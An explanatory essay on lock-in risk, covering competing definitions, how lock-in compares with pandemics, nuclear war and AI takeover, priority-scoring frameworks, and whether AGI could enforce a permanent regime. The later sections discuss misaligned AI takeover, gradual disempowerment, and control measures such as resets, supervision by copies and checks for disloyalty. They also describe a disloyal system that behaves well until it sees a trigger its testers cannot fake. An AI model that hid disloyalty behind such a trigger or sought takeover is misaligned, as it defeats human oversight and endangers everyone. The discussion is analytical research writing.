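# How Lock-in Risk Ranks Against Other Existential Risks

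## What lock-in is and which threats it is compared with

Lock-in occurs when civilisation, or a large part of it, enters a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. People who study risks to the long-term future compare it with engineered pandemics, nuclear war and loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI), and they disagree about how high it should rank.

Suppose the ruler of a state that dominates the world writes a constitution and wants it to stay in force after her death. Earlier rulers with this aim died, could not fix the values of the next generation, and left behind institutions that drifted from their purposes. This ruler has artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all tasks at least as well as humans. She trains an AGI to understand the constitution and makes enforcing it the AGI's goal. Her police and army consist of AI systems and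 robots, which obey the AGI in any dispute about what the constitution requires. She stores copies of the AGI in many places and has the original check its successors from time to time, so the constitution stays in force after she dies.

The case adapts one from the philosopher William MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the fullest argument that it is technically feasible for such an institution to last at least millions of years. This kind of lock-in, in which AI or other digital systems copy, preserve and enforce fixed goals or rules, has no settled name, so "digital lock-in" is a working label here. The case does not specify whether the constitution is good.

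### Three definitions

MacAskill popularized the idea in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He defines value lock-in as an event that causes a single value system, or a set of them, to persist for an extremely long time, but he states no minimum length. Lock-in in this sense need not be bad. MacAskill compares present society to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but which may cool and set, and the final shape could be beautiful or deformed (quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, 2022).

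Finnveden and colleagues call a feature of the long-term future locked in at some time if there was notable uncertainty about it beforehand and only a much smaller set of possibilities has any real probability afterwards. The definition covers any important feature, not just values. Human extinction counts, and so would many independent groups leaving to settle space in different directions, if that made global coordination permanently impossible. Their narrower term, global value lock-in, requires that all powerful actors hold values from a much-reduced range and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. This need not be permanent, but it must last for millions of years and substantially affect how valuable the future is.

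The probabilities in their definition are those that an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, while still treating things like the weather as random. This lets someone who is unsure about a regime's prospects say that the regime is 50% likely to be very stable, which is a different claim from saying that it has a 50% chance of surviving.

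*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research group Forethought, gives the most recent definition. Lock-in occurs when civilisation enters a state, "or the basin of attraction of a state", that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. A basin of attraction is the range of conditions from which civilisation would slide into the state without further pushing. The definition covers institutions and the division of resources as well as values. It is the strictest of the three on duration because it includes the word "ever".

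All three differ from an older definition, on which lock-in means that people *cannot* change course. *Value lock-in* (2022), an EA Forum encyclopaedia entry, says that the values determining the long-term future "can no longer be altered". In the example of the dead ruler's constitution, her AGI has the power to rewrite the constitution at any time but never will, because she built it not to want to. Whether change is possible in that case depends on whose abilities we count, which is why Finnveden and colleagues reject the ability-based definition. MacAskill's 2025 essay similarly argues that powerful agents who could reshape society but never do are among the central cases the concept is meant to capture.

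Defining lock-in in terms of likelihood makes the category very broad. MacAskill gives the example of whether the United States or China becomes the dominant power after the arrival of superintelligent AI that does what its makers intend. The winner's system of government might change beyond recognition over the following centuries, but which country won might still affect how well the future goes. Under the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, this could be a lock-in event even though no regime has become permanent. MacAskill accepts this and concludes that no sharp line separates lock-in from other lasting effects of history. Readers of a lock-in probability therefore need to know which kind of lock-in its author meant, because counting every large and lasting reduction in uncertainty gives a higher number than counting only permanent regimes.

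The duration of lock-in is also disputed. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that even a power that ruled Earth's civilisation for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so lasting "forever" is not at issue. This is an objection to "ever", if we take the word literally, but not to the threshold of millions of years. It also offers little comfort, since a tyranny that ended after a billion years would be hardly more tolerable than a permanent one.

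The 2026 definition is the most convenient for ranking risks, provided it also covers large parts of civilisation. MacAskill points out that a single country could use AGI to lock in its own order and then hold on to a stable share of world power. It would be odd to exclude such a country just because its neighbours remained free.

### How lock-in overlaps with existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. The standard classification, from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The precipice* (2020), sorts existential catastrophes by what remains afterwards. Extinction leaves a world without humans, and unrecoverable collapse leaves a world without civilisation. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation survives intact, but in a terrible form with little or no value.

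Ord divides the dystopias into three kinds. In the first, hardly anyone wants the world they live in, but the structure of society keeps them from coordinating to change it. In the second, a small group wants that world and forces it on the rest. In the third, people want that world because they are mistaken about what they are missing. The dead ruler's constitution, if it is cruel, seems at first to create the second kind, but this could become the third. MacAskill observes that after AGI a regime could design new members of its population, digital or biological, to endorse it. A regime certain of its citizens' loyalty has no need to watch them, so stable totalitarianism, meaning a totalitarian regime that lasts for many centuries or indefinitely, is only one form that a permanent dictatorship could take.

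Ord uses the language of lock-in for all existential catastrophes: "Losing our potential means getting locked into a bad set of futures." This broad sense includes extinction, so asking whether lock-in matters more than extinction would compare a whole category with one of its parts. A useful ranking needs a narrower sense of lock-in, limited to futures in which civilisation continues in a fixed form. Extinction is permanent, but it falls outside this sense because it leaves nobody living under a social order.

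Even in this narrower sense, some lock-ins are not existential risks. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example called Strong World Government, which it uses to argue against Maxipok, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. In the example, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone on Earth. A world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but it would also fix in place a more authoritarian and less diverse society, lowering the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. That permanent loss is a regrettable lock-in but not a drastic loss of potential, so a list of priorities limited to existential risks would omit it.

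Some lock-ins might be good. Finnveden and colleagues suggest, for example, that people might want to make basic human rights permanent. They also find it plausible that a good institution could resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting and moral reflection, and they add that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from ever locking in. A sufficiently good lock-in would presumably count as what Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed to call an existential eucatastrophe, an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves examines how useful that notion would be in practice.

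MacAskill is wary of aiming for lock-in. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he says he would push towards open-minded and exploratory values if lock-in were coming anyway, but thinks it would be better still to remove the risk altogether. He also concedes that a society may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson thinks this concession weakens MacAskill's position more than he realises, because a central power strong enough to hold back competition between nations while humanity deliberates is itself a likely way for values to freeze. Anyone who proposes to spend money on preventing lock-in has to take this objection seriously, since some of the proposed remedies look a good deal like lock-in themselves.

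### Rulers, machines and drift

In human-led lock-in, a person, group or state uses obedient AI to entrench itself. The usual first step is extreme power concentration. *New 80k problem profile*, a post announcing a study for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes this as AI enabling a small group of humans to amass huge unchecked power over everyone else. Such a group might still fall after ten years, so its power becomes a lock-in only if it is extremely unlikely to end.

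In an AI takeover, AI systems with goals that their developers did not intend gain control from humans. The resulting order could be as stable as human-led lock-in, because the same copying and checking would preserve the AI systems' goals. The two differ in whether alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them, has succeeded. A takeover happens because alignment has failed, whereas the dead ruler must have succeeded at it, or she could not have trusted an AGI with her constitution. If humanity makes little progress on alignment and keeps building more capable systems, Finnveden and colleagues expect that the alternative to stable human institutions is probably rule by misaligned AI, not business as usual. Progress on alignment can therefore lower the risk of takeover while giving a would-be ruler the reliable AI systems she needs. How far this happens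 in practice depends on who controls the systems.

In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence step by step because machines become the more competitive choice for labour, decision making, art and even companionship. This requires neither a tyrant nor an AI rebellion. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* presents the process as a substantial risk even if AI improves only incrementally and AI systems do not coordinate to seek power. Fenwick (2025), in *Gradual disempowerment*, stresses that incentives may lead people to hand over control of the economy, politics and culture a little at a time, even where efforts to keep AI systems from seeking power have succeeded. The process ends in lock-in if humans can no longer take back that control. The idea is less settled than the other two, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges disagreement about how serious the problem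 is and how it relates to alignment.

Hanson complains that MacAskill conflates two processes of this kind. In the first, an immortal power with stable values might take over the world, while in the second, decentralised competition in a stable universe might make the "fittest" values the most common. The complaint is fair and matters for anyone allocating money, because limits on what one ruler may order an army of robots to do would help against the first process but do little about the second, which has no one in charge.

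### The threats that compete for the same resources

AI takeover is the risk most similar to human-led lock-in, because both depend on very capable AI and may arrive at about the same time. It is also the hardest to compare with lock-in as a whole, because a takeover by machines with stable goals is itself a lock-in, and adding the probabilities of the two risks would count it twice.

Engineered pandemics are outbreaks of pathogens that people have designed or altered to be more dangerous than natural ones. The worst fear is a weapon that would let a small group kill everyone. Trying to guard against such a weapon could cause a lock-in, as in the case of Strong World Government.

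Great power war, meaning war between the most powerful states, threatens the long-term future mainly through nuclear weapons. Smoke from a nuclear war could block sunlight and ruin harvests. Ord recalls that nuclear war so dominated twentieth-century thinking about existential risk that philosophers discussed the new issues under the heading of "nuclear ethics".

Extreme climate change means warming severe enough to endanger civilisation, well beyond the harms governments already plan for. The main existential concern is that it might contribute to a collapse from which humanity could not recover. In his 2022 book, MacAskill considers this outcome unlikely because civilisation has proved resilient.

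People have limited time and money to divide among these threats, so they have to decide where the next person or dollar should go. That may not be the worst threat, which may already have enough people working on it or offer nothing useful for a newcomer to do. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* counts that problem among the most pressing in the world but advises most people, for now, to keep it in mind rather than work on it directly, because the field is so young that badly executed plans could backfire.

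## How a problem is scored as pressing

When 80,000 Hours compares global problems, it looks for those where one more person would make the most difference, "given how effort is already allocated in society". A problem is pressing in this sense if one more unit of work on it has unusually large expected benefits. A problem can therefore become less pressing because more people start working on it, even if the world has not become any safer.

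Nobody can observe the good that one more worker does by making a permanent dictatorship slightly less likely. The usual approach is to split this quantity into three parts that people can estimate separately. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, first proposed such a split, with the labels importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives a version with units, and calls the factors scale, solvability and neglectedness:

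(good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar)

Scale is the good done for each percent of the problem solved. Solvability is the percentage of the problem that each percent increase in resources would solve, and in practice estimators ask what doubling the resources would achieve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more person or dollar increases those resources, so it is high when few people work on the problem. Multiplying the three cancels the percentage solved and the percentage increase in resources, which leaves the good done per extra person or dollar.

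Probability affects a problem's score only through scale, which for a threat that may never happen is roughly its probability multiplied by the loss it would cause. A likely threat can therefore be a small problem if it would do little damage. Even a large problem may not be pressing if it is hard to solve or already gets a lot of attention. Ageing causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health and few institutes work on its underlying causes, but many scientists think it very hard to prevent. Mass immunisation of children works extremely well, but governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously, so a new donor may find little left to do.

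Problems can differ a thousandfold or more, so 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points mean a tenfold difference. Adding the scores is then equivalent to multiplying the factors. For the factor called scale, a problem gets 16 points if solving it would cut the risk of extinction by 10%, and 14 if it would cut the risk by 1%. An equal increase in the expected value of the future earns the same points, which matters for lock-in because it may leave everyone alive. The 5% loss in the Strong World Government example would score between 15 and 16 if it were certain.

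### Two invented threats

Suppose threat A has a 3% probability and 1,000 people working to prevent it, while threat B has a 0.3% probability and 30 people. Either would cause the same loss. Doubling the effort on either would solve 10% of the problem, meaning it would cut that threat's probability by a tenth.

| | Threat A | Threat B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 3% | 0.3% |
| People already working on it | 1,000 | 30 |
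| Increase in effort from one more person | 0.1% | 3.3% |
| Share of the problem that this person solves | 0.01% | 0.33% |
| Resulting fall in the probability | 3 in a million | 10 in a million |

B is about 3.3 times as pressing as A, although it is only a tenth as likely. Relative to the existing effort, a newcomer to B adds about 33 times as much as a newcomer to A, and dividing by ten for B's lower probability gives 3.3. The ratio would be the same for any solvability figure, as long as both threats shared it. The headcounts are invented but realistic, since 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people working on AI alignment and control at around 1,000, and on many other risks in the tens.

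If the loss is the whole future, A scores about 27 points in total and B scores 28. According to 80,000 Hours, a total of 28 means that one extra person reduces existential risk by 0.001%, the ten in a million shown in the table. The organisation treats a gap of three points or less as a close call, and is reasonably confident in an ordering only when the gap reaches four points, a factor of a hundred. A one-point lead is therefore not enough to be sure that B is the better choice.

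B's lead would also disappear as more people worked on it. With 100 people on B the two threats would tie, and after that a newcomer should choose A. If each further doubling of effort solves the same share of either problem, the best way to divide all 1,030 people is in proportion to the probabilities, with about 936 on A and 94 on B. B can thus be the more pressing threat today even though A deserves ten times as many people, so a list of pressing problems is not a plan for dividing a whole society's efforts.

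The score also depends on how broadly a problem is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that "combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health", because malaria is an especially promising part of the whole. In the same way, "preventing AI-assisted coups" might score above "preventing lock-in" even if everyone agreed on the facts. An estimator must use the same definition throughout. Someone who includes every possible permanent order in the probability of lock-in, but counts only the few specialists on coups as working on it, will make lock-in look far more pressing than it is.

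Much of the relevant work may also be done under other names. Most progress against ageing, for example, probably comes from general biomedical research, not from the few people who study ageing directly. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort under neglectedness and adjusts solvability for indirect effort, because doubling a small direct effort achieves less where other people have already tried the promising approaches. Courts, election monitors and computer security researchers may be doing indirect work against lock-in, so anyone who uses a low headcount for lock-in should consider lowering its solvability too. In the example, B's lead disappears if doubling the effort on B would solve 3% of the problem instead of 10%.

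### Significance, persistence and contingency

People who disagree about threats to the long-term future mostly disagree about scale, which the formula treats as a single number. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) breaks scale into separate factors, an approach MacAskill also uses in his 2022 book.

*Visualizations of the significance* (Jakob, 2022) illustrates two of the three terms with decisions that the city of Oslo might make. The city could spend money this winter on flu vaccines or on snow sculptures. Both would matter only for the winter, but the vaccines would do more good in that time, so they have greater significance. Stone sculptures might be less pretty than snow ones, but they would last longer, so they have greater persistence. The third term, contingency, concerns what would have happened anyway. If the city was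 going to put up the same stone sculptures next year, buying them now gains only one year of sculptures.

MacAskill and colleagues define the terms so that their product is the change in value that an event brings about. Let T be the time for which some state of affairs lasts if the event happens, ΔT the part of that time which the event adds, and ΔV the value which the event adds. Then:

significance = ΔV ÷ ΔT

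persistence = T

contingency = ΔT ÷ T

In their example, a state of affairs would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods. Without the event, it would exist only in the second and third periods. With the event, it exists in all four, so persistence is 4 and contingency is one half. Significance is 4.5, the average of the 1 and the 8 that the event adds. Multiplying the three gives 9, which equals the sum of the 1 and the 8.

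Contingency makes a large difference to how lock-in scores. Suppose a general seizes power in a state that dominates the world and founds a dictatorship that lasts five million years. If his coup had failed, a rival would have founded an equally bad dictatorship fifty years later that ended on the same date. Persistence is five million years, but contingency is only 50 divided by 5,000,000, or 0.001%. Stopping the general would spare the world fifty years of tyranny, so crediting his opponents with preventing all five million years would overstate their achievement by a factor of 100,000.

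A careful estimate of scale would already account for this, because a full solution would have to remove whatever made the second coup possible. MacAskill and colleagues therefore present their framework as a way to estimate importance within the older formula. But a reader who sees only a single score for scale cannot tell whether its author considered the second coup.

They also describe a version that treats probability as a fourth factor. Contingency then becomes the sum of the percentage changes that extra work makes to the significance, persistence and probability of the state of affairs. People can work on lock-in by making the bad outcome less likely, shorter, or less bad while it lasts. A 1% cut in the expected duration of a lock-in is worth as much as a 1% cut in its probability. Nobody can make extinction shorter or milder, so nearly all the work against it has to aim at reducing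 its probability. Scoring lock-in only by how far people can reduce its probability may therefore undervalue work on it, though how much depends on whether there are realistic ways to shorten or soften a lock-in.

When yearly loss and duration are both uncertain, multiplying their averages can give the wrong expected loss. Suppose a lock-in is equally likely to be mild and long, losing 1 unit of value a year for a million years, or harsh and short, losing 10 units a year for a century. The expected loss is about 500,000 units. Multiplying the average yearly loss (5.5 units) by the average duration (about 500,000 years) gives about 2.75 million, more than five times too high. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this error by defining significance under uncertainty as the change in expected value divided by the change in expected duration. The error would be easy to make with lock-in because the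 worst regimes need not be the most durable.

### Personal fit and closing windows

The scores so far assume an average newcomer. 80,000 Hours adds a bonus for personal fit, which is how likely someone is to excel in a field given her skills, knowledge, connections and motivation. It says the best people in a field often achieve 10 to 100 times what the median worker does. A tenfold advantage would be three times as large as B's lead over A, so someone who would be outstanding on A and average on B would achieve more by working on A. Her donations would still do more good on B, because her dollar buys as much there as anyone else's.

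A problem is also more pressing if people can work on it only for a limited time before the outcome is fixed, and lock-in may be the extreme case. Jakob summarises the argument that if society sets like the glass in MacAskill's comparison, the outcomes people create now will last a long time and later generations will have less power to change them. For example, if the first AGI gains a lead that nobody can overcome, the values it pursues will probably dominate the future.

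People's understanding and their technological power to shape the world have both grown so far, which suggests waiting and saving resources for later, wiser use. Jakob replies that people have few reliable ways of passing on power with their intentions intact. For example, Scotscare, a charity founded to help Scots in London when they were poor and faced discrimination, still operates long after those conditions ended, though its founders would presumably have wanted it to change course.

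Researchers disagree about how unusual the present is. MacAskill himself has argued that our era is very unlikely to be especially influential over how well the rest of history goes. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, criticises both of his arguments and finds his definition of an influential time ambiguous. This disagreement does not settle how urgent lock-in is, since the opportunity to act on it could be closing now even if other eras matter as much.

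A closing window also affects the ranking less than one might expect. Suppose someone plans to spend a decade on each of the two invented threats, and the outcome of threat B will be fixed ten years from now. She should start with B even if A scores higher, because A can wait. But if she has only this one decade, she should work on whichever threat scores higher. The window affects her choice mainly because of what other people can do later. Thousands may join the work on A over the next fifty years, and some may do what she would have done, whereas nobody can help with B once its window has closed. 80,000 Hours admits that it has no general way to account for future effort, beyond considering where resources are heading as well as where they are today.

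### When a small field is no advantage

Because the units cancel, the formula is true by definition, and some critics think this makes it empty. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, notes that under certain idealised definitions the product of the three factors equals expected value. The factors are then no longer rules of thumb, and he doubts that people use them this way in practice. The formula also fails for a field with no workers, since the first recruit is an infinite percentage increase. 80,000 Hours can reply that the three parts are easier to estimate than the whole, and for empty fields it assumes that every problem already receives at least $1 million unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

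B's lead depended on the assumption that a large field and a small one have the same solvability, which can be false. The assumption is reasonable if progress X grows with the logarithm of the amount of work W, so that each doubling of W solves the same share of the problem. Then X = a log W, and the next worker adds roughly a/W, which is large when W is small. But MacAskill and colleagues point out that a small W is a reason to join only if returns diminish. If every worker on either threat solved 0.01% of it, regardless of how many others were working on it, A would be ten times as pressing as B and the ranking would follow the probabilities.

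The usual reason to expect diminishing returns is that people take the best opportunities first. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, argues that returns should be logarithmic in areas made up of many dissimilar problems, such as research, industrial innovation and lobbying for policy changes. He cites data on drug approvals, experience curves, quality of life and the historical progress of research. Much of the work on lock-in would be research or lobbying, so the argument applies to some extent. But his data come from fields with long records, and work on lock-in has hardly any record. Returns curves also differ in scale and shape from one problem to another, as Oesterheld stresses, so thirty people may be plenty for a small problem but very few for a large one.

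New fields are an exception to the rule that extra work does more good on a more neglected problem. *A cause can be too neglected*, a 2020 post on the EA Forum, gives the examples of baitfish, fish stocking and rodents fed to pet snakes, which nobody seemed to be working on. Whoever starts on such a problem has to build up the knowledge from scratch, hire only beginners, and persuade donors to care about something they have never heard of. A donor who wants to support suicide hotlines avoids these difficulties because she can fund organisations that already know how to run them. Oesterheld makes a similar point, in a passage quoted by a commenter on the post, that many interventions at first have increasing returns from learning, economies of scale and specialisation.

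Other commenters reply that a correct estimate of solvability already includes set-up costs, because a small percentage increase in a very new field's resources solves little of the problem and the score should reflect this. This is arithmetically correct, but set-up costs still matter in practice, since an estimator can't score a new field by its headcount without also working out how far along it is. One commenter suggests specifying the size of the investment. If a field achieves almost nothing until it has fifty people, the 31st recruit adds little, but a foundation that can pay for a hundred recruits gets past the threshold and may do very well. The post calls set-up costs only a minor argument, which the value of finding out whether a new cause is promising can outweigh. 80,000 Hours grants that increasing returns might occur at very small scales, but it is unsure even of that because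 early work also has this information value.

Scoring is also difficult when a problem yields no benefit until it is completely solved. A half-developed vaccine protects nobody, and a rule that every army's AI systems must refuse to help in a coup may achieve little if the most powerful army is exempt. Dividing such a problem into percentages seems meaningless, and whoever adds the last piece would get all the credit. 80,000 Hours therefore uses expected values, counting a 10% chance of solving the whole problem the same as certainly solving a tenth of it.

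All-or-nothing problems can have diminishing returns in this sense. Cotton-Barratt argues that when nobody knows how difficult a problem is, the expected benefits often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. Suppose a solution might need anywhere between 10 and 10,000 people, and each tenfold range is equally likely to contain the true number. Growing the field from 10 people to 100 then adds one third to the chance of success. Growing it from 100 to 1,000 adds another third, but takes ten times as many recruits. This answers the objection as long as people are that uncertain about the difficulty. If campaigners know that a treaty will be worthless without offices in ten capitals, and they can only afford three, they should probably not start, even if the cause is very neglected.

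Neglectedness is also less useful when one piece of work changes the value of another. Feng writes in another EA Forum post that neglectedness is a valid criterion when the benefits are modular, additive and independent, as with bed nets against malaria, but that spillovers between pieces of work can produce increasing returns. Safeguards against lock-in seem more likely to have these spillovers. For example, a method for checking whether an AI system has secret loyalties is more useful if a law requires developers to use it, and the law is more useful if the method works. The first few people in such a field may therefore each achieve less than the next few.

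MacAskill and colleagues propose replacing neglectedness with leverage, which is the progress the next worker would make divided by the average progress per worker over the whole task. In their worked example, fully solving threat B would take 3,000 people, who would each solve 0.033% of it on average. The next recruit would solve 0.33%, so leverage is ten. If returns were linear, leverage would be one however few people worked in the field. Leverage directly measures whether easy work remains, whereas a headcount is only indirect evidence. But estimating leverage requires knowing roughly how much work the whole solution would take, and nobody has a good basis for that number in the case of lock-in.

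## Whether AI could make a social order permanent

Every regime in history has fallen or changed a great deal, and none has lasted close to a million years. Anyone who takes digital lock-in seriously has to explain why a regime enforced by AI would not end for the same reasons earlier ones did.

### What has ended regimes so far

Outside enemies ended many past regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before Germany lost the Second World War, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded. *AGI and Lock-in* gives these examples, and others in which outsiders changed a regime without conquering it. Japan had almost entirely suppressed guns during its isolation, but its government took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their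 system because people in non-totalitarian countries were obviously richer and happier.

Regimes also fall to resistance at home. Sometimes the army or the security services launch a coup, or stand aside while someone else does. A ruler whose soldiers are loyal machines need not worry about that. But a population sometimes overthrows a regime even when the regime's supporters fight to defend it, so the ruler also needs overwhelming force to rule out a successful revolt.

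Death threatens a social order more slowly, by replacing a dictator with a successor who may want different things, or one generation of voters with the next. Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Yet an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that without ageing the average dictator would have held power for only four more years. Both can be right, because a dictator who never ages can still lose a war or fall to a coup. Ending ageing would do little to prolong most regimes while the other dangers remained.

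Values can drift even when nobody seizes power. Agriculture brought people into larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky adds that rulers have never been able to monitor everything in their territory, that droughts and shortages disrupt their plans, and that most elected governments want to improve their societies rather than preserve them.

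Technology could weaken all of these forces. Machines need not age, surveillance could become nearly complete, and disruptive inventions would end once people had invented everything important. The historical record is therefore weaker evidence against lock-in than it first appears, since every past regime had to rely on people, who die and sometimes disobey. But as Sandberg's four years illustrate, a regime needs protection from all the main dangers at once, because any one of them can end it.

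### How an AGI could keep a constitution in force

In an early version of the case that AI could provide this protection, the physicist Jess Riedel argued in *Value lock-in notes* (2021) that if AGI with stable goals exists, it will be technologically feasible for it to fix those goals permanently. Much of the dispute is about whether such an AGI could exist. Two years later, Riedel, Finnveden and Shulman tried to show in *AGI and Lock-in* that an AGI's goals could be made stable.

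"AGI and Lock-in" argues that an institution could preserve its goals, pursue them faithfully and stop anyone from interfering for at least millions of years. The argument assumes that AGI, which need not be superintelligent, exists and costs no more than human labour. It also assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself.

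Preserving the goals is the easiest part. Writing already lets people influence others after they die, but it leaves out most of what they thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. The ruler from the earlier example could store an AGI that had spent years discussing hard cases with her, and later officials could ask it what she would have wanted.

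Copying protects the stored AGI from small errors. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a one in a thousand chance of corruption before the next check, and the institution restores the data by majority vote. With three copies, the vote gives the wrong result about three times in a million. With five, it does so about once in a hundred million, and each further pair of copies makes errors rarer. The institution can protect calculations in the same way, by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common answer. For a calculation of *w* steps, the total work grows in proportion to *w* log *w*, so even enormous calculations remain practical.

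The method works only if the errors are independent. A meteor that hits a computer centre destroys every copy in the building, so the ruler stores copies in many places. Only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then erase them all.

### Why a perfect copy might still drift

Getting an AGI to pursue the ruler's goals requires a solution to the alignment problem, which nobody has yet. Finnveden and colleagues point out that lock-in needs only a solution to an easier version of the problem. Aligned human-level systems would be enough, and they could be slow and expensive because a dominant institution can ban unaligned competitors. Their goals also don't have to match the ruler's perfectly, since she might well prefer an AGI that shares most of her values to a long line of human heirs.

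A correctly aligned AGI could still change. Error correction guarantees that a computer runs its program properly, but that program includes learning, and what the AGI learns might alter what it wants. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if an AGI's are too, new experience could shift them. The meaning of the concepts in the constitution could also change. If it bans weapons of mass destruction, and 40,000 years later someone invents a device that the founders would have had no word for, it might be unclear whether the ban applies.

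The institution could start an unused copy of the original AGI and ask it to rule on the device. This copy has had no time to drift, but someone has to explain 40,000 years of technology to it, and the explanation might sway its verdict. To reduce that risk, the institution could start several copies, give them the facts in different orders and let them argue. If they cannot agree, it could pick a safe option, such as banning the device, and keep its systems away from the question in future. For everyday work, it could reset its AGIs often, have less experienced copies supervise them, and inspect their internal workings for signs of disloyalty.

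Testing could miss a disloyal system that behaves perfectly until it receives a signal its testers cannot fake, such as the solution to a mathematical problem they cannot solve. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising systems closely whenever such an input appears, and reading the systems' reasoning directly. It is uncertain whether anyone will be able to read an AGI's reasoning well enough to do this, though an institution that chose its systems partly for their readability would have a better chance.

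As a last resort, the institution could forbid philosophy, or halt all technological and social change so that no new dilemmas arose. This would make the goals much easier to keep stable, but a civilisation that stopped developing too early might not learn to leave Earth before the Sun makes it uninhabitable.

Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of this part of the argument than of the rest. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but have no proof that they have found every source of drift. They conclude that an institution could more likely than not eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. That seems about right, although the institution would have to rely on safeguards that nobody had tested over a million years.

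### Who could overthrow it

An institution whose soldiers, engineers and administrators were AGIs would not need anyone else's cooperation, so a general strike would not bring it down. Its opponents would have to attack it, and it could watch them. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, assigning one AI to watch each person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 per person per year. If prices fell sixfold each decade, the slowest historical rate the paper cites, the cost would be about $2,400 after twenty years. Prices may fall more slowly because current hardware is approaching physical limits, but a society with AGI would probably be much richer.

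The institution probably would not need to watch everyone constantly. It would have to stop people from building weapons that could destroy or rival it, and from leaving for parts of space that it did not control. It might not need to censor them, because ideas that spread among powerless people would not threaten it. The main uncertainty is cybersecurity, since a highly centralised world might be vulnerable to hacks that a decentralised one would survive.

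Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in would be feasible, but they say little about how likely anyone is to bring it about. Perhaps hardly anyone would want an institution they could not later change. Or perhaps most people would agree about what is good after enough reflection, in which case philosophically curious institutions might all end up with similar goals wherever they started. They also don't claim that lock-in would need a world government and an elaborate plan. If people stopped dying, ran out of things to invent and could easily align AGI with any goal, values might stabilize without anyone trying very hard.

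### How long is permanent?

A regime can be more or less permanent, and a little arithmetic shows how much stability a very long life requires. If the chance that the regime ends in any given year is a constant *r*, its chance of lasting *T* years is

(1 − *r*)^*T*

| Chance of ending each year | Even chance of lasting | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
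| 1 in 100 | 69 years | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 years | 90% | practically zero |
| 1 in a million | 690,000 years | 99.9% | 37% |
| 7 in 10 million | about a million years | 99.9% | 50% |

A regime with a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending each year would seem permanent to most people living under it, but it would have almost no chance of lasting a million years. Its total yearly risk is roughly the sum of the risks from each danger it faces. Ord estimates the existential risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or one in a million per year. Even if an AI-enforced order faced only that risk, it would more likely than not end within a million years. To be likely to last that long, it would have to withstand natural disasters better than humanity can now. *AGI and Lock-in* gives reasons to expect that it would. Diseases do not infect computers, and asteroids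 and supervolcanoes do most of their global damage by blocking sunlight, which nuclear-powered machines could do without.

We do not know *r*, and averaging our guesses can mislead us badly. Suppose we think a regime is 90% likely to be fragile, with a yearly exit chance of 1%, and 10% likely to be very stable, with a yearly exit chance of one in 10 million. The average exit chance is about 0.9% a year, which suggests that the regime will last about 110 years. But the fragile kind lasts 100 years on average and the stable kind 10 million, so the expected duration is about a million years. Nearly all of that comes from the 10% chance that the regime is very stable. If it survives a thousand years, we should be almost certain that it is the stable kind.

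The chance of exit may also fall over time. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes leaders who can secure their power for only ten years at first, use those years to secure the next twenty, and use those to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If they have a 10% chance of losing power in each of these periods, they have about a 17% chance of lasting a million years, because that takes only 17 periods. If they instead had a 10% chance of losing power every decade, their chance of lasting that long would be practically zero.

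Even these leaders eventually lose power, because they face a 10% risk of losing it in every period. If the risk started at 10% but halved each period, they would have about an 81% chance of never losing power. So "permanent" could be literally accurate, but only if the risks keep shrinking fast enough, and nobody has shown that they would.

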